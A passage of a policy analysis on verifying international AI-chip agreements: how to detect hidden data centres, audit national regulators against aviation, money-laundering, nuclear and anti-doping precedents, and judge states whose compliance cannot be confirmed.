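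They also object that a search for buildings would turn up many with no AI chips in them, since more than 80% of the electricity used in data centres in 2024 went to work other than AI. Inspectors would have to ask for access to these buildings, including some that run governments' classified networks.

Some researchers are more hopeful about finding the buildings that house the chips. Wasil and colleagues suggested that electricity use might reveal secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic about the methods, but they think the rest of verification can succeed only if the search for hidden sites does. If that search fails, inspectors see only the chips that states choose to show them.

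Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centres, but they think tracking data centres alone might be enough for domestic rules, where owners are less able to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that chip tracking holds up better as the sites that matter get smaller. They say that if chip tracking worked perfectly, the body would need to search for chips already in circulation only once, when the agreement began. They also doubt that research should concentrate on detection, because progress there may be harder.

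Scher and Thiergart may be too pessimistic about finding chips spread across many small sites. If inspectors had an independent 10% chance of finding each of the twenty sites, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. Finding one would uncover only 5,000 chips, but it would prove that the declaration was incomplete. If the chance for each site were 1%, the chance of finding at least one would drop to 18%. The result depends almost entirely on how well the methods work on sites of around 5 megawatts, and most of the published evidence on that is Clymer's four misses.

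The size of site that matters is also likely to shrink as AI methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the number of chips needed for a given task falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a task that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 1,100 in two years. Satellites can find most sites of the larger size, but the smaller one would look like a supermarket.

For most countries, this favours starting with the factory count and using the site search to follow up any shortage. If the count shows that 30,000 chips are missing, the body knows roughly how many to look for and can begin with the last recorded buyers. But until inspectors can count the output of Chinese factories, the body would have to search for sites in China without knowing whether any chips were missing.

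## Auditing the national authority that enforces the law

An international body could leave most inspections of AI chip owners to each country's national authority and check whether that authority does its job, which is roughly how governments monitor one another's airlines and banks. Such audits are good at finding a weak or careless authority, but much worse at finding a government that keeps chips out of its own registry or orders officials to falsify it.

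The main advantage of auditing national authorities is that there are far fewer of them than there are chip owners. There are only about 200 countries, and most have few chips to register. National officials can also get a search warrant, which foreign inspectors can't. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) adds that companies' secrets are safer if only their own government's regulators go inside. The national authority acts as a "firewall" between the companies and the international staff.

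### What the auditors would examine

Auditors would first read the law to see who must report, which chips are exempt, and whether officials can enter a building and punish an owner who refuses. A lawyer could do this without a site visit. Finding out whether officials apply the law is harder, and staff numbers are a good place to start.

Suppose an authority has six inspectors and claims 500 site visits a year. If each visit takes two inspectors three days, plus two days of paperwork each, it uses ten working days. Six inspectors who each work 200 days a year can make 120 such visits. The other 380 were either very short or never happened, and travel receipts should show which.

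Penalties are harder to interpret. If an authority has fined nobody, the chip owners may all have complied, or the authority may never have checked. But many European data centres failed to file their first energy reports, so an authority that reports no late or missing forms in its first year is probably not checking. Auditors learn more by following about 30 cases from the first sign of a missing chip to the letter, the visit and the payment of the fine.

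Auditors should also repeat some of the authority's inspections. If the authority inspected 200 sites last year and invented the results for 20 of them, auditors who draw 20 sites at random have an 89% chance of picking at least one with an invented result. If it invented only five, the chance is 41%. An invented result can still match the auditors' count if the owner reported its chips accurately, so auditors should also ask the site's technicians whether an inspector ever came.

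### Nuclear material: the outsiders measure for themselves

The IAEA relies heavily on national authorities. Its standard agreement, from the early 1970s, requires each state to keep a national system of accounts for nuclear material. Plant operators keep records and take a physical inventory, usually once a year, and the state reports the results to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, then count and weigh items and send samples to the agency's own laboratories in Austria.

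The agreement requires the IAEA to make full use of the national system and to take account of how well it works. A good system can therefore reduce the number of inspections but not eliminate them, because the agreement also requires independent measurements. The IAEA publishes no score for national systems. If a national system is poor, the IAEA has to do more of the checking itself, and it can send advisers at the state's request.

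Argentina and Brazil, which both once had secret nuclear programmes, use a variation that might suit chips. Since the early 1990s, their joint agency has sent each country's inspectors to the other's plants, and the IAEA checks both countries as well. Inspectors from a rival country have good reason to look hard, but the rivalry would also make the host worry more about spying.

Of the three models compared here, this one requires the least trust in the state, at least for declared material. It is also the most expensive, because an international body that counts chips itself needs many of the inspectors that auditing the national authority was meant to make unnecessary.

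### Aviation: a score for each country's oversight

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits governments instead of airlines. Its auditors work through several hundred questions on subjects such as legislation, licensing, staff training and accident investigation. A typical question is whether the state has enough qualified inspectors for the airlines it oversees. The score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer, so a country with 480 satisfactory answers out of 700 gets 69%.

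That was also about the world average in the early 2020s. ICAO's safety plan set targets of 85% by 2026 and 95% by 2030. Countries have tended to do much better on having laws than on having enough qualified staff. A chip audit would probably show the same pattern, since a country can copy another's law in a few months but would need longer to train 50 inspectors.

ICAO cannot ground an airline, and the consequences of a bad audit come from other governments. In 2015 ICAO published a serious safety concern about Thailand, which had licensed airlines without adequate checks. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lowered Thailand's rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. The FAA, which does its own assessments,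 did not restore the top rating until 2025.

Poor countries can also get help. Trager and colleagues describe how, after a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from ICAO, Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and three other countries donated courses. They also credit the system with a fall in accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. This is weak evidence for the audits, because they became compulsory only in 1999, after decades of improvements in engines, radar and training.

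A country can also score well despite a serious failure. The United States has long scored well, but the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A chip authority that let data-centre companies certify their own inventories could look just as professional in an audit.

Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that aviation is a better model for AI than nuclear control, because nuclear technology was restricted from the start, while AI is already part of daily life. This is a fair point about AI in general, but for chips the more important difference is in what governments want. Hardly any government wants its own airliners to crash, so aviation auditors mostly deal with officials who lack money or skill, whereas a government that is hiding chips wants the audit to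 fail.

### Money laundering: separate marks for law and practice

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) deals with a problem closer to that of chip reporting, since some of the governments it assesses have powerful citizens who profit from weak enforcement. Assessors, mostly officials from other countries, study documents and then spend about two weeks in the country interviewing regulators, prosecutors and banks. They rate the country's laws against 40 recommendations. They also rate how effectively the laws produce each of 11 intended results, such as successful prosecutions, as high, substantial, moderate or low.

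The two sets can differ widely. The share of countries with satisfactory laws rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, which Trager and colleagues present as a sign of success. But the FATF's own 2022 review found that while 52% of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws on company ownership, only 9% were effective at preventing the misuse of companies and keeping track of who really owns them. A chip registry also records owners, some of whom use shell companies, so the 9% figure is perhaps the most discouraging one for anyone who plans to judge a reporting law by its text.

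The FATF can put a country with bad enough ratings on its "grey list", which means close monitoring, or on its "black list". After its October 2025 meeting, the grey list had 20 countries and territories and the black list had three (Iran, Myanmar and North Korea). Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. South Africa was on the grey list from February 2023 to October 2025 and had to complete 22 actions to get off it. Some of these actions required more investigations and prosecutions, but a government can increase both without catching major offenders.

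Ratings can also go out of date quickly. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest rating both for its rules on identifying companies' real owners and for their results. Congress then passed a law making companies report their owners to the Treasury, and the FATF raised the rating for the rules in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies from the reporting requirement. Countries that have been on the grey list are likely to remember that the United States never has.

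### Certifying countries and cutting off the rest

Trager and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and the capacity to enforce them reliably. One possible standard would require licences for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips, and operators would have to account for every such chip they bought from the manufacturers. The organisation could also keep its own record of where chips are and who owns them, which would help it judge whether a government was telling the truth.

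Countries in the scheme would refuse to import products made with AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell it chips. Trager and colleagues suggest that countries should have to impose these restrictions to be certified themselves. Ordinarily, punishing a cheat takes a political decision, and each government would like another to go first. Under this rule, the restrictions would apply automatically, and governments that wanted to spare a cheat would have to agree to change the rules. However, if a country with a very large market left, others might follow until little remained of the scheme.

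Belfield proposes a narrower bargain, in which only countries with a certified system of AI regulation could import advanced chips. This would be easier to apply than a ban on AI products, because a customs officer can recognise a server but can't tell which country's AI helped design a car. Chip supply is also unusually easy to restrict. Many production steps depend on one to three companies, whereas each item that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

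#### The version of December 2026

Trager (2026), writing in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, makes the case again with the FATF as the main model. The FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration by seven governments, without a treaty. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards. Trager thinks governments could set up an AI body the same way within months. It would get data from the firms that supply computing power and from agreements with leading developers, without sending inspectors into companies.

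As Trager argues, adoption of the standards would be easy to check because laws are public. Anyone could learn, without visiting the United States, whether it requires companies to report AI incidents. But the FATF's experience suggests that adoption is less informative than compliance. A law requiring owners to report chips doesn't show that they do, and data from cloud companies would not cover a military laboratory that owns its own machines.

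The 2023 proposal covers only civilian AI, so a national authority could pass every part of its audit while the defence ministry hid its own chips.

#### Who could cut off whom

Trager's article lists exports that some countries could withhold: Dutch lithography machines, German optical equipment, South Korean memory, and Japanese and Taiwanese materials for making chips. Most countries make none of these, so a threat to stop supply would be serious. It would work more slowly on a state that already has plenty of chips, because those chips would keep running. The threat would probably weaken every year against China, which is building its own supply chain.

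These governments also seem unlikely to use it against the United States. ASML builds the light sources for its machines in California, and several of the countries on the list rely on American troops or weapons for their defence. If the United States failed its audit, it could threaten them in return. The scheme would therefore be strictest with countries that have little power over chips, most of which also have few chips.

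Such countries have already faced this with the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. Ramos notes in *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* that countries joining it have to endorse principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), even if they had no say in writing them. China has since announced its own AI organisation, with 38 member countries. It concentrates on helping developing countries use AI, but if it ever began certifying regulators too, a country that failed one body's audit could apply for the other's.

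Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that poorer countries should still want strong international rules, because they mostly consume advanced AI models and may suffer a disproportionate share of the harm. It also notes that China has strategic reasons to resist rules made elsewhere and that the United States fears restricting its own companies. Trager expects both countries to join, especially if their trading partners do. That looks optimistic for the United States after President Trump attacked "globalist" control at the General Assembly in September.

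Trager and colleagues partly answer the complaint about unequal treatment. A small country could ask the international staff to monitor its companies directly and avoid the cost of building its own agency, though it would still have to punish violations. Direct monitoring should also make the findings more believable. They cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who said a notice that a building's owner had inspected the lift would be less convincing than one from a lift-inspection company. For powerful countries, they suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That might persuade those states to join, but it would add to the inequality.

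### Watching the authority gather chips

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, domestic police and intelligence agencies would help locate AI chips, and international inspectors would take over once the chips were in monitored buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten found that this treaty was the only one of eight proposed agreements that would gather chips into monitored buildings.

The search is the part most worth auditing, because a chip that the police overlook never reaches the building where inspectors are waiting. International staff who accompany the police can see whether officers open locked rooms, read serial numbers and seal the crates before loading them. Ten teams could attend every move if a country had to move the chips from 400 sites in the 120 days that the treaty's main text allows for registration, and each move took three days.

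But the police would choose which sites to search. Foreign staff could confirm that officers had properly emptied a rented warehouse in Leeds without ever learning of a second one in Hull. They would need their own list of addresses, from manufacturers' sales records or from other governments. They would also need the right to ask the police to visit any of those addresses the same day, so that a refusal would at least be on record.

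### How Russia's anti-doping system passed its audits

Russian sport shows what can happen when the national authority helps athletes cheat. Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, tested athletes, and a laboratory in Moscow analysed the samples. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) checked that RUSADA had adopted the right rules, accredited the laboratory and sent it test samples to see whether it could find banned drugs.

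According to Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated Russian doping for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 2016, the laboratory told the sports ministry when an athlete's sample looked positive. A deputy minister then decided whether to protect the athlete, and if he chose to, the laboratory entered a negative result in WADA's database. This went on from about 2011 to 2015. McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes had taken part in the cover-up or benefited from it.

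WADA's test samples measured the laboratory's skill but revealed little about whether it reported honestly. WADA became suspicious and threatened in 2013 to suspend the laboratory for unreliable results, but the laboratory improved enough to keep its accreditation. At the Winter Olympics in Sochi a few months later, foreign specialists worked alongside the Russian staff, and a team of WADA observers watched the testing programme. But at night, the Russian staff passed sealed bottles through a hole in the wall to intelligence officers, who had found a way to open them. The staff then replaced the urine with clean samples that the athletes had provided months earlier.

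#### What exposed it

The first breakthrough came from an employee of RUSADA, Vitaly Stepanov, who began writing to WADA in 2010. WADA thought it lacked the power to investigate, and Stepanov and his wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova, eventually took their evidence to the German journalist Hajo Seppelt. After Seppelt's documentary was broadcast in December 2014, WADA appointed an independent commission in response. The commission found that the laboratory had destroyed 1,417 samples shortly before WADA's staff arrived, although WADA had told it to keep them.

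The laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, left Russia and described the Sochi operation to *The New York Times* in 2016. McLaren's experts then found physical evidence supporting his account, including scratches inside the bottle caps and samples with more salt than a human body could produce. They could find this evidence only because a laboratory in Switzerland still had the bottles.

In 2018 WADA readmitted RUSADA on condition that Russia hand over the Moscow laboratory's data. Russia did so in January 2019, but a whistleblower had already given WADA an earlier copy of the database. Investigators compared the two and found that someone had deleted positive results and inserted fake messages to discredit Rodchenkov. Without the earlier copy, the changes would have been much harder to prove.

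#### What changed

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) gained the power to investigate in 2015. It has since built up an investigations department, opened a confidential channel for informants and adopted a scale of penalties for national agencies that break the rules. British officials helped run tests in Russia while RUSADA, the Russian anti-doping agency, was suspended. New rules also require laboratories to be independent of the organisations whose samples they test.

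In 2019 WADA banned Russia from major championships for four years over the altered data, but an appeal court halved the ban, and Russian athletes without doping bans could still compete under a neutral name. WADA's new powers would probably expose a similar scheme sooner, but WADA would still depend on an insider willing to talk. An insider who talked about a military chip programme could face a long prison sentence.

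### An audit plan for a chip registry

The plan in the table is for a country that has registered 100,000 chips and inspects 200 sites a year. The last column gives a rough judgement of whether a dishonest state could stage a good result.

| What the auditors do | What they might find | Could the state stage it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the law and its exemptions | Missing powers; military sites left out | Yes: it can pass a good law and ignore it |
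| Compare staff, pay and travel with the visits claimed | Visits that never happened | Partly: it can send real inspectors only to safe sites |
| Watch inspections that the authority has arranged | Poor training | Yes, easily |
| Repeat 20 past inspections, chosen at random | Careless or invented results | Partly: it can prepare known sites if it has warning |
| Trace fines to court and bank records | Fines that nobody paid | Yes: it can fine a few small companies |
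| Arrange for a willing company to leave 160 chips out of its report | An authority that never compares sales with holdings | Only if someone warns it |
| Interview staff alone, and take tips from abroad | Orders to ignore certain owners | Partly: it can frighten people into silence |
| Compare today's registry with sealed copies from earlier quarters | Records that someone has rewritten | No, but the records may have been false from the start |
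| Ask for the location of chips picked from foreign manufacturers' records | Chips missing from the registry | Difficult if the auditors then ask to see the chips |

The deliberate omission is the most unusual item, but it has a precedent. In 2007, investigators from the US Congress's audit office set up a company that existed only on paper and obtained a genuine licence for radioactive materials, which showed that the regulator was not checking applicants properly. For chips, the government would have to agree to the tests in advance without knowing when or where they would happen, and the company would need a promise of immunity from prosecution.

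Repeating the 20 inspections would take up most of the audit. At ten person-days each, they would keep ten people busy for four weeks. The other items are mostly office work, so even a small organisation should be able to carry out a full audit every two or three years, with a few surprise visits in between.

Manufacturers' records are the closest equivalent to the second copy of the Russian database, because they were outside the state's reach before the audit began. Suppose a country has 120,000 imported chips and has left 20,000 of them out of its registry. Each serial number that auditors draw at random from the manufacturers' records has a one-in-six chance of belonging to an unregistered chip, so a sample of 17 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The authority could claim that the chip had broken or never arrived, but it would need a convincing explanation for each one. The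 check would be less reliable in China, because many of the records would have to come from Huawei, and the government could tell Huawei what to write.

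## Judging a state whose compliance cannot be confirmed

An international body will often end a year without confirming a state's declaration or catching the state in a lie. The state may have refused a visit or closed some sites on security grounds. The evidence may conflict, or inspectors may have found nothing wrong using checks that would have missed a lot. Other governments still have to decide how worried to be, and that depends mostly on how much more likely the same outcome would be if the state were hiding chips than if it were not.

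### Refusals and closed sites

Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a state has a hidden cluster, and inspectors ask to visit an ordinary warehouse. A state with a hidden cluster might refuse 80% of the time, and an honest one 20%, perhaps out of pride or because its lawyers object. Of 1,000 such states, 100 would have hidden clusters and 80 of those would refuse, as would 180 of the 900 honest ones. A refusal would raise the chance of a hidden cluster from 10% to about 31% (80 in 260). That is a good reason to press for a visit, but more than two-thirds of the states that refused would be honest.

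Baker and colleagues note that a body could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear inspection, or that an agreement could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The second option seems better for chips, because the body can report a refusal as a fact without claiming to know what is in the warehouse.

The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council just because it cannot verify compliance. In practice, according to Baker, it seems to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. One such case was North Korea, which declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment. IAEA samples showed that it had done so more than once, and American satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste sites. The IAEA asked to inspect the sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, describing them as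 military sites, and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Honest governments also keep foreigners out of military sites. If 60% of honest states would refuse a visit to an intelligence agency's data centre, a refusal raises the chance of a hidden cluster only from 10% to 13%. That small increase is not reassuring, because a government that wants to hide chips can put them at a military site.

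A delayed inspection may not settle whether a state has complied either. In 1997 Iraq closed its "presidential sites" to UN weapons inspectors. The UN Secretary-General negotiated access, and inspectors toured eight of the sites the following spring. They found no banned weapons, but many of the buildings had no documents or computers left in them.

Nuclear agreements offer a partial solution. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, but the state must keep the agency informed of the total amount. A chip agreement could similarly require a state to list its closed sites and the power supply of each. At roughly 1 megawatt per 1,000 H100s, a closed site with a 10-megawatt supply could hold about 10,000, or more computing power if it used newer chips. Other states could then assume that every closed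 site was full. Five such sites would add 50,000 H100s to the declared total, which might be an overestimate but would give other states an upper limit, unless a site had a secret generator.

### Evidence that conflicts

Asking a state for an explanation can be useful because false explanations are hard to keep consistent. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms. But Baker recounts that the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007.

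However, a state with gaps in its records may not be hiding anything. Iraq destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, much of it in secret, and could not later prove what it had destroyed. Before the 2003 invasion, the American and British governments treated the missing items as weapons that Iraq still had. American investigators searched the country afterwards and found no stockpiles. A state that scraps 20,000 chips without witnesses could likewise be unable to prove it and be suspected of keeping them.

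Suppose the factory count suggests that 30,000 chips are missing, but a search of the country finds no hidden site. Assume such counts raise an alarm for 60% of states with a hidden cluster and, because of errors, for 5% of honest states. If the chance of a hidden cluster was 10% before the alarm, it is 57% afterward. If the search had only a 20% chance of finding the cluster, its failure lowers that figure to about 52%. The body would probably learn more by rechecking the count, tracing serial numbers and scrap certificates, than by repeating a weak search.

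### A clean result from weak checks

Before 1991, inspectors regularly and correctly found Iraq's declared nuclear material in order, but they missed its secret weapons programme. Some of that work took place in other buildings at the same research centre they were inspecting.

How reassuring a clean result should be depends on the detection probability, *d*, and on how likely a hidden cluster seemed beforehand, *p*. After a clean year, the chance that there is one is:

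*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 10% and *d* is 60%, the result is 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4%. If *d* is only 20%, the result is 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8%, which is only slightly below the 10% assumed before inspections began.

| Chance of a hidden cluster beforehand | After one clean year, 60% detection | After one clean year, 20% detection | After five clean years, 60% detection | After five clean years, 20% detection |
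|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 4% | 8% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 29% | 44% | 1% | 25% |

The starting probability of a violation is a judgement, and governments will disagree about it. After a clean report from a check with a 60% chance of detecting a violation, an ally that started at 1% could reasonably lower its estimate to 0.4%, while a rival that started at 50% could reasonably lower its estimate to 29%.

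The calculation also assumes that an honest state always gets a clean result, that any hidden cluster exists for the whole year, and that the detection probability is right for a cluster of that size. The last assumption is the weakest. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites detect most sites above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, so the same search could justify a high detection probability for 100,000 H100s in one building and a very low one for 1,000. The body should therefore report its results by site size.

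The five-year columns apply only if inspectors get a new chance to find hidden chips each year. If none of their methods can reach the hiding place, the later years add nothing, and the middle row stays at 4% or 8%. The state might also start hiding chips later. If there were a 2% chance each year that it built a new hidden cluster, a clean year at 20% detection would only offset that new risk, and the doubt would stay between 8% and 10% indefinitely. At 60% detection, it would settle at a little over 1% after each clean year.

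An annual detection rate can also make inspections look more effective than they are. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can complete a very large training run in 90 days. If the chance of detection is spread evenly over the year, a 60% annual chance is only about 20% over 90 days, and a 20% annual chance is about 5%.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

Baker lists Iran, Libya and Syria as states that, like Iraq, built secret nuclear facilities while under the standard inspection agreement without the IAEA noticing. In 1997 the IAEA's member states approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement meant to close this gap. Each state decides whether to accept it.

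A state that has accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol must declare much more, including its factories for enrichment equipment, its uranium mines and its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country. If the state can't let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way, such as by offering access to a neighbouring site.

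The protocol also changed what the IAEA is willing to conclude. The IAEA reports that a state has no undeclared facilities only if the state has both the standard agreement and the protocol, and only after an evaluation that can take years. In 2021, it had not finished that evaluation for 60 of the 132 states with both, so it did not give that assurance for them. A chip body could likewise confirm that declared chips are in place while leaving open whether there are others.

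According to Baker, no state is known to have built a secret plant for making nuclear fuel or weapons material while the protocol applied to it. But the protocol has rarely been tested, and Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under it. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at all three suspected sites they sampled there, which Iran struggled to explain.

Chips leave no such particles. Once the owner has moved them, inspectors may find only an empty room with a large power supply. A right to visit any building would therefore be less useful for chips than for uranium, unless inspectors could arrive very quickly.

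### Where the suspicions come from

Inspectors who have the right to go anywhere still need to know where to look. Baker identified four states in which the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Syria. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, tips from national intelligence agencies were the main or only reason the IAEA started looking. In Iraq, it was using special powers that the Security Council had granted after the 1991 Gulf War. Baker found no case in which the IAEA's ordinary procedures were the main reason for an investigation.

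Four states are a small sample, and nearly all the evidence comes from states without the protocol in force. The evidence also covers only facilities that somebody found. Still, the experts Baker cites agree that intelligence agencies are irreplaceable, since they have spies, intercepted messages and better satellite images.

Intelligence agencies share what suits their governments, and the most capable ones belong to a few powerful states. An international chip body is therefore likely to receive many more tips about those states' rivals than about their allies, even if both cheat equally often. If it received 40 tips about China and none about Britain, it could not conclude that Britain had no hidden chips, because agencies might not have looked there or might have chosen not to share what they found.

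Tips can also be false. In 2003 the IAEA found that documents the United States had given it about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger were forgeries. Baker and colleagues list as one of the main weaknesses of intelligence that it is difficult for third parties to verify. An intelligence agency may refuse to explain how it knows something because the explanation could expose a spy. Baker suggests this is partly why the IAEA is useful even when an intelligence agency already knows about a site, since other governments are more likely to believe international inspectors who have been there.

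A chip body could reduce the bias by looking for suspicious cases itself in manufacturers' records, and by publishing how many of its visits began with a tip. It could also choose some sites to visit at random from a list of buildings with large power supplies. These visits would rarely find anything, but no country would escape attention merely because it had powerful allies.

### What inspectors found in Syria after 2024

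Such doubts about Syria have lasted more than a decade. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW, which oversees the convention, verified the destruction of all the chemicals that Syria had declared and shipped abroad. But the OPCW never accepted the declaration as complete. Its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (March 2026) records that the organisation had settled only seven of the 26 problems reported since 2014. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others.

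President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and its successor promised to help, but the first big discovery took another 17 months. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus (UN Geneva, 2026). In June the new government declared another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). Inspectors watched the destruction of 42 bombs in August, and in early November they identified what they believe is more equipment from the programme (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

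The OPCW was therefore right to withhold its confirmation for more than a decade. But the 42 bombs were empty, and the large quantities of chemical agent that the OPCW suspects Syria never declared may have been used, destroyed or moved, or may never have existed. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts a "100-percent accurate declaration" will ever be possible. The new government has handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, but it did not run the old programme. It has also lost 75 undeclared cylinders, which disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the army has opened an investigation.

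The nuclear case has moved more slowly. Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007. Syria let IAEA inspectors see the ruins once, in 2008, but kept them out of three other suspected sites, which it called military. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. In September 2025, the IAEA reported that samples taken the year before at one of those three sites contained uranium particles. Syria's new government said it had no information that could explain them.

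Undeclared chips might be easier to find after a change of government, since they have serial numbers and someone may still be using them. But 13 years is far longer than a chip's useful life, so an answer that took that long would have little practical value.

### Why governments rarely demand a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. Its council can stop one only if three-quarters of the council's members vote to do so within 12 hours. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which isn't yet in force, would require 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection. Yet no government demanded a short-notice inspection in the chemical convention's first 25 years, even though several publicly accused others of cheating. This suggests that an easy voting rule isn't enough to get governments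 to demand inspections.

A government that demands an inspection has to accuse another by name, hint at what its spies know and risk a demand in return. The inspection may also find nothing. Suppose the government thinks there is a 50% chance that a warehouse holds hidden chips, and a 70% chance that the owner could remove them before inspectors arrived. Finding the warehouse empty should lower its estimate that chips had been there only to about 41%, but the accused state would announce that inspectors had cleared it.

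The IAEA's standard agreement gives it a similar power, called a special inspection. Baker describes these inspections as rare, because governments expect credible evidence of a violation first. The agency did not use this power for the bombed building in Syria. Inspectors use the Additional Protocol's access rights far more often, typically over 100 times a year. Most of those visits are to places the state has already declared, and the visits don't require an accusation.

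Chip inspectors could make their visits similarly routine. If they had to visit ten undeclared buildings a year in every large country, some chosen at random and others because of tips, the host would not know which visits came from tips. A visit would then be less of an insult, and an agency could pass on an address without revealing so much about its source.

#### How national law can block a visit

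A chip law could copy the rules on company secrets in the US law that implements the convention, but that law also limits inspections. It lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The convention gives states no such right for challenge inspections, although it lets the host shield sensitive things during the visit. The US law also forbids sending samples to laboratories outside the United States. If a site's owner objects to a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that there has been a violation. For a routine inspection, they need only an administrative warrant.

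The foreign government making the accusation might therefore have to give its evidence to an American judge, or see the inspection fail. This is untested, because nobody has demanded a challenge inspection. A court might approve randomly chosen visits more readily, since American judges already grant administrative warrants for inspections under a neutral plan.

A chip agreement would probably face the same pressure. The US Senate might refuse to approve a treaty without a security exemption, and China would then want one too. The negotiators could at least limit how many requests a state may refuse each year and require it to report each refusal, so that it could not use an exemption written for a few intelligence sites to refuse every awkward request.

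### Why more assurance can mean more exposure

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, the War on the Rocks article on the risks of sharing data, argues that more access, meant to resolve doubts about compliance, can make agreement harder. Daley starts from work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre (2023) also quote. Coe and Vaynman hold that the openness one state needs to check another's compliance may also reveal weaknesses that the first state could exploit in an arms race or a war. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, adds that new monitoring technology doesn't necessarily help, because states can also use the information it collects for spying.

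Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, leaving the other side in doubt. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the first state more afraid of spying. Better AI tools could speed up this cycle by improving both inspection and spying.

Daley's main example is the failed talks of 1963, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Some uncertainty was real, because instruments could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. But no scientist had calculated that three inspections were too few or that seven were enough. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. Critics of a test ban also pointed out that a cheating state could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity.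 This was physically possible, but people disagreed about how practical it was, and opponents could always choose the most worrying assumptions.

A chip agreement would invite the same tactics. Someone could always describe a cluster spread over 500 basements and call the agreement unverifiable. Daley suggests that both sides test such scenarios together before their negotiating positions become fixed, have the results independently replicated, and publish the ranges of uncertainty.

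The cycle isn't inevitable. The United States and the Soviet Union later accepted many on-site inspections of missiles, and the sensor network built for the full test ban detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Daley's example is also more intrusive than a chip count, because it involves monitoring large training runs.

Daley also argues that imperfect checks can be useful. Two rivals that expect to keep developing AI might value some warning of what the other is doing, even if neither accepts a limit. With a 20% chance of detection each year, a state that planned to hide a cluster for three years would face a 49% chance of exposure, which might well deter it. But the warning has to come before the forbidden training run finishes and someone copies the model. A state that expected a short lead to become permanent would also have little reason to warn anyone.

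### What other states can do

One option is to accept a stated margin of doubt. In 1988 the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze described effective verification as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. By that standard, the acceptable margin depends on what the hidden chips could do. If a country with 5 million declared H100s might be hiding 20,000 more, the hidden chips would equal 0.4% of its declared stock, probably too few to justify a crisis. The same 20,000 would matter much more in a country that had declared 10,000, or under an agreement that banned training runs small enough for 20,000 chips to complete quickly.

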